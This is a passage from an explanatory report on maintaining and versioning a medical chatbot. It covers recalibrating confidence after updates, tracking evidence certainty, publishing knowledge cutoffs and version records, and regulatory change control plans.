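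To check the measure, people rated answers to 20 edited questions and their neighbours from 0 to 5. Ratings fell after all three main editors were used. Gu and colleagues report that quality fell more when uncertainty grew more, but the relationship is loose. Uncertainty grew most after ROME, while average ratings fell most after MEMIT. Ratings before editing also differed between the editors, from 3.05 for ROME to 3.90 for AlphaEdit on the main questions, which is unexpected because the models had not yet been changed.

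Answers can also vary more because the model has improved. A model that used to give an outdated answer every time and now gives the new one most of the time has become less certain but more accurate. The measure would also rate a model as perfectly stable if it repeated the same wrong dose in every wording. It is best used to flag answers for review. Because it needs only the model's output, a hospital that rents a hosted model can run it before and after each new version and have a clinician read the answers that have become less stable.

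### Confidence after further training

Further training can improve or worsen a model's calibration. *Confident in a Confidence Score* measures this with the prediction-rejection ratio, which scores how well a model orders its answers, from 0 for a random order to 1 for a perfect one. For the ten invented answers, a perfect order would have an AURC of 0.11, a random one 0.40, and the model's order has 0.25. The ratio is therefore (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ (0.40 − 0.11), or about 0.5, and it falls to about zero after the swap.

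*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers six models, three tasks and 12 ways of computing confidence, or 216 combinations in all. After fine-tuning, the ratio got worse in 112 combinations (43 of them significantly) and better in 104 (47 significantly), and nothing about the original model predicted the direction. The models before fine-tuning are a questionable baseline, because some were not yet really attempting the task. From the first pass through the training data to the last, the ratio got worse in 110 combinations, but only two of those changes were statistically significant.

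Fine-tuning can also make a model's stated confidence less reliable. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. On questions that invite common misconceptions, ordinary fine-tuning worsened the score by 14.7 points in one setting, while a method that adjusts the size of the training steps worsened it by 9.1.

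*Continual Calibration* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) is the most relevant study for repeated updates. The researchers trained five models on one task after another and measured their confidence through prediction sets. A prediction set contains every answer option to which the model gives a probability above a threshold. Developers set the threshold so that 90% of the sets contain the right answer. With 200 held-out questions, they would rank the probabilities the model gave to the right answers and use the 181st highest as the threshold.

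A threshold set for the old model often failed for the new one. By the end of the sequences, coverage, the share of sets containing the right answer, had fallen by an average of 20.6 points, while accuracy had fallen by 5.4. In the medical sequence, which moved from general reading questions to medical exam questions, Llama 3 8B's coverage fell by 22 points and its accuracy by only three.

Replaying old training examples did not solve the problem. In the hardest sequence, replay cut Llama 3 8B's loss of accuracy from 8.3 points to 1.7, but the model still lost 22.8 points of coverage. The paper's most striking single drop is less convincing. A small model's coverage on one task fell from 87% to 34% after training on another, but before that training it had answered only 30% of the first task's three-way questions correctly, so it had little knowledge to be confident about.

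### Recalibrating after each update

Shihab and colleagues recommend keeping about 200 labelled questions for each task, never training on them, and using them to reset the threshold after every update. They call this calibration replay. The table compares it with other remedies on Llama 3 8B in the hardest sequence.

| Remedy | Coverage lost |
|---|---|
| Keep the old threshold | 33.1 points |
| Reset one threshold, using only the latest task | 12.8 points |
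| Temperature scaling for each task | 11.4 points |
| Reset one threshold, using all tasks together | 5.6 points |
| Reset a separate threshold for each task | 1.8 points |

Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant before they become probabilities, which makes the model more or less confident on all its answers. A single threshold for all tasks can be right on average but fail on some of them. This is a reason to use separate thresholds in a medical model for, say, drug doses and screening advice, because a good average could hide poor coverage on doses.

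Labelling 200 questions for each area is a lot of work, and the labels go out of date when the guidelines do. Maintainers could take the questions from their bank of dated questions, excluding any used in training. The method applies most clearly to questions with a fixed list of options, and Shihab and colleagues treat their results on free writing as exploratory.

A new threshold doesn't make the model better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A model that ranks its answers poorly can still reach 90% coverage by returning longer lists, and a list of four possible doses is no use to a pharmacist. Maintainers should therefore record the average length of the lists along with their coverage.

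They also need to look separately at the questions an update affected. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) studied saved versions of three open models from different points in their original training. Their main measure, AUC, is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. As a control, they attached an early version's confidences, unchanged, to later versions' answers. On general knowledge questions, the copied confidences still scored about 0.83, because most of what a model knows stays the same from one version to the next.

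The copied confidences scored exactly 0.5 on the researchers' contrast sets, which contain only questions that one version gets right and another gets wrong. Better methods also scored lower on these sets than on all questions. For one model, a confidence score based on how strongly the model favoured a single answer almost matched a specially trained score on all questions (0.886 against 0.890), but fell behind on the contrast set (0.760 against 0.825). The trained score had been built using the later versions it was used to assess, an advantage no maintainer would have.

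A separate model that checks the answers can also become less reliable as the deployed model improves. Wang and colleagues tested one built on Qwen3-8B, which judged a model of similar ability well but did worse with stronger ones. Training a confidence score on several versions at once helped, but most of the benefit of training on the later versions disappeared on biomedical questions. A hospital should therefore build its own contrast set from guideline questions where the model's answer changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, at the last update. A score may look good on the whole question bank only because most of the answers didn't change.

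### When only the certainty changes

Living reviews report the certainty of the evidence, usually as a GRADE rating, separately from the result. *Guidance to Best Tools and Practices for Systematic Reviews* lists the reasons for lowering the rating, including a risk of bias, imprecise or inconsistent results, and evidence that only indirectly fits the question. Reviewers can raise the rating when an effect is large or grows with the dose.

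The certainty can therefore change while the estimate stays the same. In the earlier example, three heart drug trials gave an odds ratio of 0.73, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.96. If new trials with the same total weight found the same effect, the odds ratio would still be 0.73, but the interval would narrow to between 0.60 and 0.88. Reviewers who had marked the evidence down as imprecise might then raise its rating and drop the "probably" from "the drug probably prevents heart attacks".

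Such changes are common when evidence is arriving quickly. *Exploring the Certainty of Evidence Over Time in a Living Systematic Review* (Oliveros, Ibrahim and colleagues) compared 151 pairs of certainty ratings from successive versions of a review of COVID-19 drugs. Between 35% and 39% of the ratings changed by the next version, depending on the initial rating. Of the ratings that began as moderate, 10% rose to high and 25% fell. The direction of the effect was steadier, staying the same in 75% of those cases.

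Some teams count a change in certainty as a reason to publish an update. *Interventions for myopia control in children*, a living review, plans to republish when an effect changes by a clinically important amount or when the team's overall confidence in an estimate for a critical outcome changes.

The certainty of the evidence is different from a model's confidence in its answer. If reviewers have rated the certainty of the evidence for a drug as very low, the correct answer is that nobody knows whether the drug works, and a well-calibrated model should give that answer with high confidence. Merely lowering the probability of "the drug works" might only make the model state this slightly less often, and a user who asked once could not tell.

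For most systems, the practical approach is to treat the rating as part of the text. Maintainers can put the new rating next to the estimate in the index, then check that the model repeats both. The check is necessary because the small Qwen model that Zeng and colleagues studied was most likely to repeat old advice when only the strength or certainty of that advice had changed. Training documents can also state the rating, provided their writers keep the cautious wording.

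Ordinary editing pushes the model towards one answer, with no way to specify how certain the model should be. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (Qiu, Hakso and colleagues, 2026) describes SoftEdit, a method that takes several plausible answers with a target probability for each. It learns a small change to the model's last layer, stores that change separately, and applies it only when a question resembles the one used for the edit. Training also includes versions of the question that state the answer, so that the model learns when one answer should dominate.

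The test of SoftEdit used common-sense questions that people answer in different ways, with the share of people who gave each answer as the target. The scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B, and a score of 1 is a perfect match. "Soft" fine-tuning is ordinary fine-tuning adapted to the same targets.

| | Unedited | Soft fine-tuning | SoftEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the target probabilities | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
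| Matches them when reworded | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Matches different targets on related questions | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Keeps unrelated answers | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.76 |

SoftEdit did much better than fine-tuning, but about a quarter of the unrelated answers still changed. Qiu and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which failed partly because it can't correct a model that ranks the wrong answer above the right one.

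SoftEdit's probabilities describe how much people disagree, while GRADE rates the quality of the evidence. There is no agreed way to turn "low certainty" into a percentage for each possible answer. Hase and colleagues built an artificial world where the right probabilities were known, and the edited model's probabilities still consistently diverged from them.

Nobody seems to have shown that any method of changing a model's weights can update the certainty of a medical finding without changing the finding itself. Maintainers can test a method by asking the model what a drug does and, separately, how certain the evidence is. If a review has changed only the certainty rating, the updated model should report the new rating and the same effect size as before.

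## Telling users which version they have and how current it is

After an update passes its tests, users still need to be told which version they have, how current it is and what has changed, which is called version signalling. A parent who got "seven to 14 days" from a hospital chatbot in spring and "seven days or fewer" in autumn can't tell whether the second answer is a correction or a mistake unless the hospital explains the difference.

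### What a living review tells its readers

PRISMA 2020 is a checklist of what any systematic review should report. The *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)* adds four items for living reviews.

| Item | What authors report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Living mode parameters | How often they search each source and repeat the other steps, and when they plan to stop | A COVID-19 team planned daily searches, weekly results online and a new Cochrane version at least every six months |
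| Changes to methods | What changed since the previous version, and why | A team stopped searching Chinese databases in February 2021 because they had added nothing that altered the evidence |
| Changes to results | Studies added or removed, and any other change that matters | A team removed a retracted trial that had shown large benefits from ivermectin |
| Authors of each version | Who worked on each version, and in what role | A review of chest imaging listed every change to its authors since the protocol |

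Authors only need to describe changes since the previous version, because a running list of every change would burden them and their readers. Someone who has missed three versions therefore has to read three sets of changes.

PRISMA-LSR also includes an item on whether review authors applied new methods to studies already in the review, but its developers found no published example of a review reporting this. Maintainers of a model have a similar choice when they change how they score their question bank. Unless they also rescore the old version of the model, an apparent improvement may come from the new scoring.

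Between versions of a review, authors can publish a status notice. It gives the date of the latest search, any eligible studies found since the last version, whether the authors are adding them, and when to expect the next version. If the authors are retiring the review, the notice gives the reason. The notice is also dated, so readers can tell whether it is still current.

Authors should report when nothing has changed, so that returning readers don't have to reread the review and know how far to trust its old conclusion. In the study of 100 reviews described earlier, 23% showed a signal that they needed updating within two years of publication. A reader of a two-year-old review with no status notice should therefore allow for about a 23% risk that such a signal has appeared. If the team searched a month ago and found nothing important, the risk falls to about 1%, assuming that signals arrive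 at a steady rate and the search would have caught any. Similarly, a hospital could tell its users that it ran its question bank on 1 December and no answer needed changing.

### What model providers publish

Providers usually publish a knowledge cutoff, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives one date, 30 April 2026. Anthropic gives developers two dates, the end of the training data and the "reliable knowledge" date, through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives June 2026 for both.

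The two dates can be months apart. The same page lists Claude Haiku 4.5's knowledge as reliable to February 2025, while a help page for users, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, says its training data ends in July 2025. Someone who read only the help page would think the model's knowledge was five months more current. A 2025 version of Google's *Gemini models* page listed the latest update separately from the cutoff. For one preview model these were May and January 2025, so a recent update doesn't guarantee recent knowledge.

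Some model names always refer to the same weights, while others switch to a newer model without any change in the customer's code. Google offers "auto-updated aliases" that switch to each new stable model, and OpenAI's "chat-latest" follows the model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* records the release of "chat-latest" on 5 May 2026 and new snapshots on 28 May, 24 June and 6 August. A hospital using that name would have had four models in just over three months. In these entries, OpenAI announces each switch but doesn't describe how the answers changed.

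Users can't tell from a model's name alone whether it refers to a fixed model or is an alias that can switch to a newer snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed model, while "claude-sonnet-4-5" was an alias for the most recent dated snapshot. Anthropic calls it a "common misconception" that its newer undated names switch to newer snapshots.

Fixed weights don't guarantee identical behaviour either. Anthropic warns that changes to the surrounding system, such as its safety classifiers, occasionally produce minor differences. In March 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images but kept the model's name. A month earlier, when it made GPT-5.2 faster, it told customers that the weights were unchanged. Users benefit from being told that the weights haven't changed, just as they benefit when a review team reports that it found nothing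 new.

Providers also announce when they will withdraw a model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most models and three for specialised ones, but preview models may get only about two weeks. It publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can check. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice, after which requests to the model fail.

Even developers can find these notices confusing. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer asked whether the retirement of a dated GPT-5 mini snapshot also applied to the undated model name. OpenAI's retirement table lists both, with a shutdown date of 11 December 2026.

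Customers can lose their own updates when OpenAI retires a model. Fine-tuned models are retired on the same schedule as their base models, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers won't be able to start new self-service fine-tuning jobs. A hospital that had fine-tuned a model on new guidance would have to find another way to supply that guidance when the model is retired.

### Measuring where a model's knowledge ends

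Researchers have two main ways to estimate an effective cutoff. The first uses dated text, such as copies of the same encyclopaedia articles from successive months. They calculate the model's perplexity on each month's copies:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

A model that gives every token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. The month with the lowest perplexity is the estimate, because the model predicts that month's text best.

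*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compared such estimates with the known end of the training data for 13 models. The average gap was 2.71 years. For OLMo 2 7B, whose training data ended in December 2023, the estimate was September 2018. Perplexity is therefore a poor guide to when training data ended, but the estimate may still accurately reflect what the model learned, which could have come mostly from older copies of documents. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which many hosted services don't provide.

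The second way is to ask about dated events. For LLMLagBench, Pęzik and colleagues had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports, then selected about a fifth by hand. They rejected questions that a model could answer without having seen the news, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo. The model that drafted the questions also scored each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the correct one.

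An algorithm then looks for dates at which the average score changes. It divides the timeline into stretches and chooses the division with the lowest total:

total = squared differences from the average within each stretch + penalty × number of breaks

Suppose eight scores in date order are 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, and the penalty for each break is 2. With no break, the average is 1 and the squared differences from it add up to 6. A break after the fourth score gives averages of 1.75 and 0.25, and the sum of squared differences falls to 1.5. Adding the penalty gives 3.5, which is less than 6, so the algorithm keeps the break. A second break would add another 2 and reduce the sum by at most 1.5, so the algorithm stops at one.

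| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Where scores dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023 and May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |

A single date would hide the early drops in Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma, and it wouldn't show what a model does after its knowledge runs out. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of questions about events after its last drop, but GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% and tried to answer the rest.

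The effective cutoff also depends on the subject. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as monthly inflation rates and share prices. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance on facts dated after mid-2021. Its developer gives December 2023 as the cutoff, and Pęzik and colleagues estimated October 2023 from news questions. Exact monthly figures probably appear less often in training text than major news does. Treatment advice could have a different cutoff, so a medical product needs its own estimate, based on questions about treatment guidelines.

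A model may also know things from after its stated cutoff. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When told that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi to 15 November. It may have guessed, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. Paleka and colleagues conclude that only the release date sets a firm limit on what the weights contain, though a later system prompt can still add newer facts.

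Old knowledge can affect a model's advice without any sign that it is old. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The EU had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024. The model's answer relied on older, less protective American standards and included no caveat about whether they were current.

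### Why asking the model doesn't work

When a user asks a model how current it is, the answer can be wrong. In Pęzik and colleagues' tests, Grok-4 gave a knowledge cutoff a year earlier than the one its developer stated. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, nearly three years before its stated cutoff.

Qian and colleagues tested whether models do better when asked about individual facts. They asked each question twice, once for the answer alone and once with options that paired an answer with "I know this value" or "I do not know this value". To reduce lucky guesses, they scored accuracy on 1,340 facts that a model couldn't get right by repeating the previous month's figure or always predicting no change in interest rates. Random guessing would get about 27% right.

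GPT-5 answered 76% of these correctly. It said it knew only 38% of the full set, yet it answered correctly on 61% of the facts it said it didn't know. Llama 3.3 70B had the opposite problem. It continued to say it knew facts dated up to early 2023, although its accuracy had fallen to chance for facts from well before then. What the models said about whether they knew a fact was therefore not a reliable guide to whether they did.

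Telling GPT-5 to answer as if the current date were in the past cut its claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1% but hardly changed its accuracy. The instruction changed how the model described its knowledge but didn't remove that knowledge. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar pattern. They inferred the year a model treats as the present from the verb it used after phrases such as "In 2022 there", since "was" suggests the past and "will" the future. When the prompt stated a different year, the year the model gave when asked changed in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its verbs changed in only 1.7%.

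These studies used economic facts and verb tenses, so the percentages may not apply to medical advice. The findings are still a good reason for a product to take its dates from the maintainers' records rather than from the model.

### The date in the prompt

The current date in the system prompt can change answers even when the question has nothing to do with time. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested six open models on general knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and programming. They varied only the date, between 2024 and 2026. Repeated runs with the same date gave identical output.

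Between two dates, a median of 6.6% of answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The overall score moved by a median of only 2.3 percentage points because many switches cancelled out. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3% of answers. The average share of switched answers ranged from 2.7% for Mistral's models to 15.9% for SmolLM3.

A hospital that tests its old version on Monday and its new one on Tuesday could therefore blame the update for changes caused by the date. Zahran and colleagues found that none of the 11 evaluation tools they examined fixes the date by default, and they recommend fixing, logging and reporting it. Maintainers should use the same date when they compare versions. They should also repeat the most important questions on several dates, because the live product still needs today's date to answer some questions.

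### A version record

Maintainers can put all this in a version record with a separate date for each part of the system. The hospital and figures below are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and status | Version 14, released 3 December 2026. Maintained monthly; next check due 4 January 2027. |
| Weights | Hosted model with a fixed name, in use since 5 October 2026. Provider's stated cutoff: June 2026. Accuracy on our questions drops for guidelines published after mid-2025. |
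| Edits and further training | None |
| System prompt | Revision 9, 20 November 2026. Includes today's date. |
| Evidence search | 1 December 2026, covering 40 topics. Found four new guideline versions. |
| Index | Rebuilt 2 December 2026. Four guidelines added and their earlier versions hidden. |
| Retraction check | 3 December 2026, using data from 2 December. One trial withdrawn; no answer relied on it. |
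| Changed answers | Nine. Example: antibiotics for a young child's urinary infection, from "seven to 14 days" to "seven days or fewer", because the paediatric society changed its guidance. Full list attached. |
| Evidence not yet added | One preprint on stroke prevention, on the watch list |
| Tests | Release test run on versions 13 and 14 with the prompt date set to 2 December 2026. Nine intended changes and two harmless changes of wording. No contradictions about doses, durations or who should get a treatment. |
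| People | Prepared by the information specialist; approved by a paediatrician and a pharmacist |
| Way back | Version 13's prompt and index saved. Same model, with no retirement announced. Last restored successfully on 2 December 2026. |

If the hospital published only "updated 3 December 2026", users might assume that the whole system was current to that date. The model's stored knowledge becomes sparse more than a year before then, which matters whenever it answers without searching. The hospital also has to give the index date and the search date separately, because maintainers can rebuild an index without searching for new evidence.

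The hospital should keep its own copy of this record and of the material behind it. OpenAI scheduled its stored prompts and its evaluation platform for shutdown on 30 November 2026, so customers who relied on them had to move that material elsewhere.

Maintainers may be unable to return to a previous model because its provider has retired it or restricted access to it. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and withdrew it on 30 November, so a hospital that switched to a newer model in mid-November had about two weeks to switch back. In September 2026 Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them, so other customers could not use them as a fallback. Maintainers should record the retirement date of their fallback model and choose another before that date.

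Restoring an earlier version can also bring back old mistakes. Version 13's index still contains the longer antibiotic course and the retracted trial. If a new system prompt caused the problem, maintainers should restore only the old prompt and keep the new index. If they have to restore everything, they should reapply the safety corrections before anyone uses the system, then give the result a new version number.

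### What belongs in an answer

Few parents will open a version record, so the answer itself should include the most useful parts. In its answer about the urinary infection, the chatbot could add: "Source: American Academy of Pediatrics, 2026. Evidence checked to 1 December 2026. Before version 14, this service advised seven to 14 days."

Ordinary software should add the date of the last search covering the topic, taking it from the record. It should show the date only when the answer relies on a document that the search covered, because a recent date could make an old answer look more trustworthy. If the model answered from stored knowledge, or the question fell outside the 40 topics, the software should display a notice that nobody has checked the answer against current evidence.

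A note about a change reaches only people who ask again, so a parent who got the old advice in spring may never see it. For a change that could prevent serious harm, such as a lower maximum dose, the hospital should try to contact earlier users if it has their permission and knows what they asked.

Nobody seems to have measured whether users of a medical chatbot notice an evidence date or act on it. There is also little evidence from living reviews. PRISMA-LSR's developers could not recruit any consumers for their project, and call for interviews and focus groups to find out how readers prefer to learn about changes. The confusion over model names and retirement notices suggests that even technical users misread version information.

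A hospital could test its wording cheaply by showing one group of parents the answer with the date and change note, showing another group the answer alone, and asking both how recently someone had checked the advice. It should also ask what they would do if an older leaflet at home disagreed, because the date does little to help a parent who remembers it but still follows the leaflet.

### Announcing changes in advance

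Medical device regulation offers a way to tell people about updates before they happen. In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes a device normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

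The FDA's December 2024 guidance for devices that use AI recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changing a device have three parts. The first describes the planned changes, including whether they will be automatic and whether they will reach every site. The second is a protocol for gathering data, retraining, testing against preset criteria, and releasing the update. It also covers how the manufacturer will inform users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. If a change fails its tests, the manufacturer should not release it.

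This goes further than a living review's schedule, which gives the timing of updates but not what kinds of change they may contain or what would block them. The planned changes should be specific enough to test and generally keep the device within its intended use. A plan for software that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays might cover retraining on images from new scanners, but adding tumour detection would normally need a new application.

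The rule applies only to software that the law treats as a medical device, and that classification depends largely on what the maker intends the software to do. The rule does not usually cover general-purpose chatbots, even though people ask them about their health. A manufacturer that builds a device on a hosted model may also struggle to write a credible plan, because the provider decides when to change the surrounding system or retire the model.

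A hospital not covered by the rule could still publish a short plan. The hospital might commit to replacing guidelines on its 40 topics each month, blocking any release that contradicts itself about a dose, and announcing model changes at least two weeks ahead. Users and clinicians could then compare each version record with these commitments.
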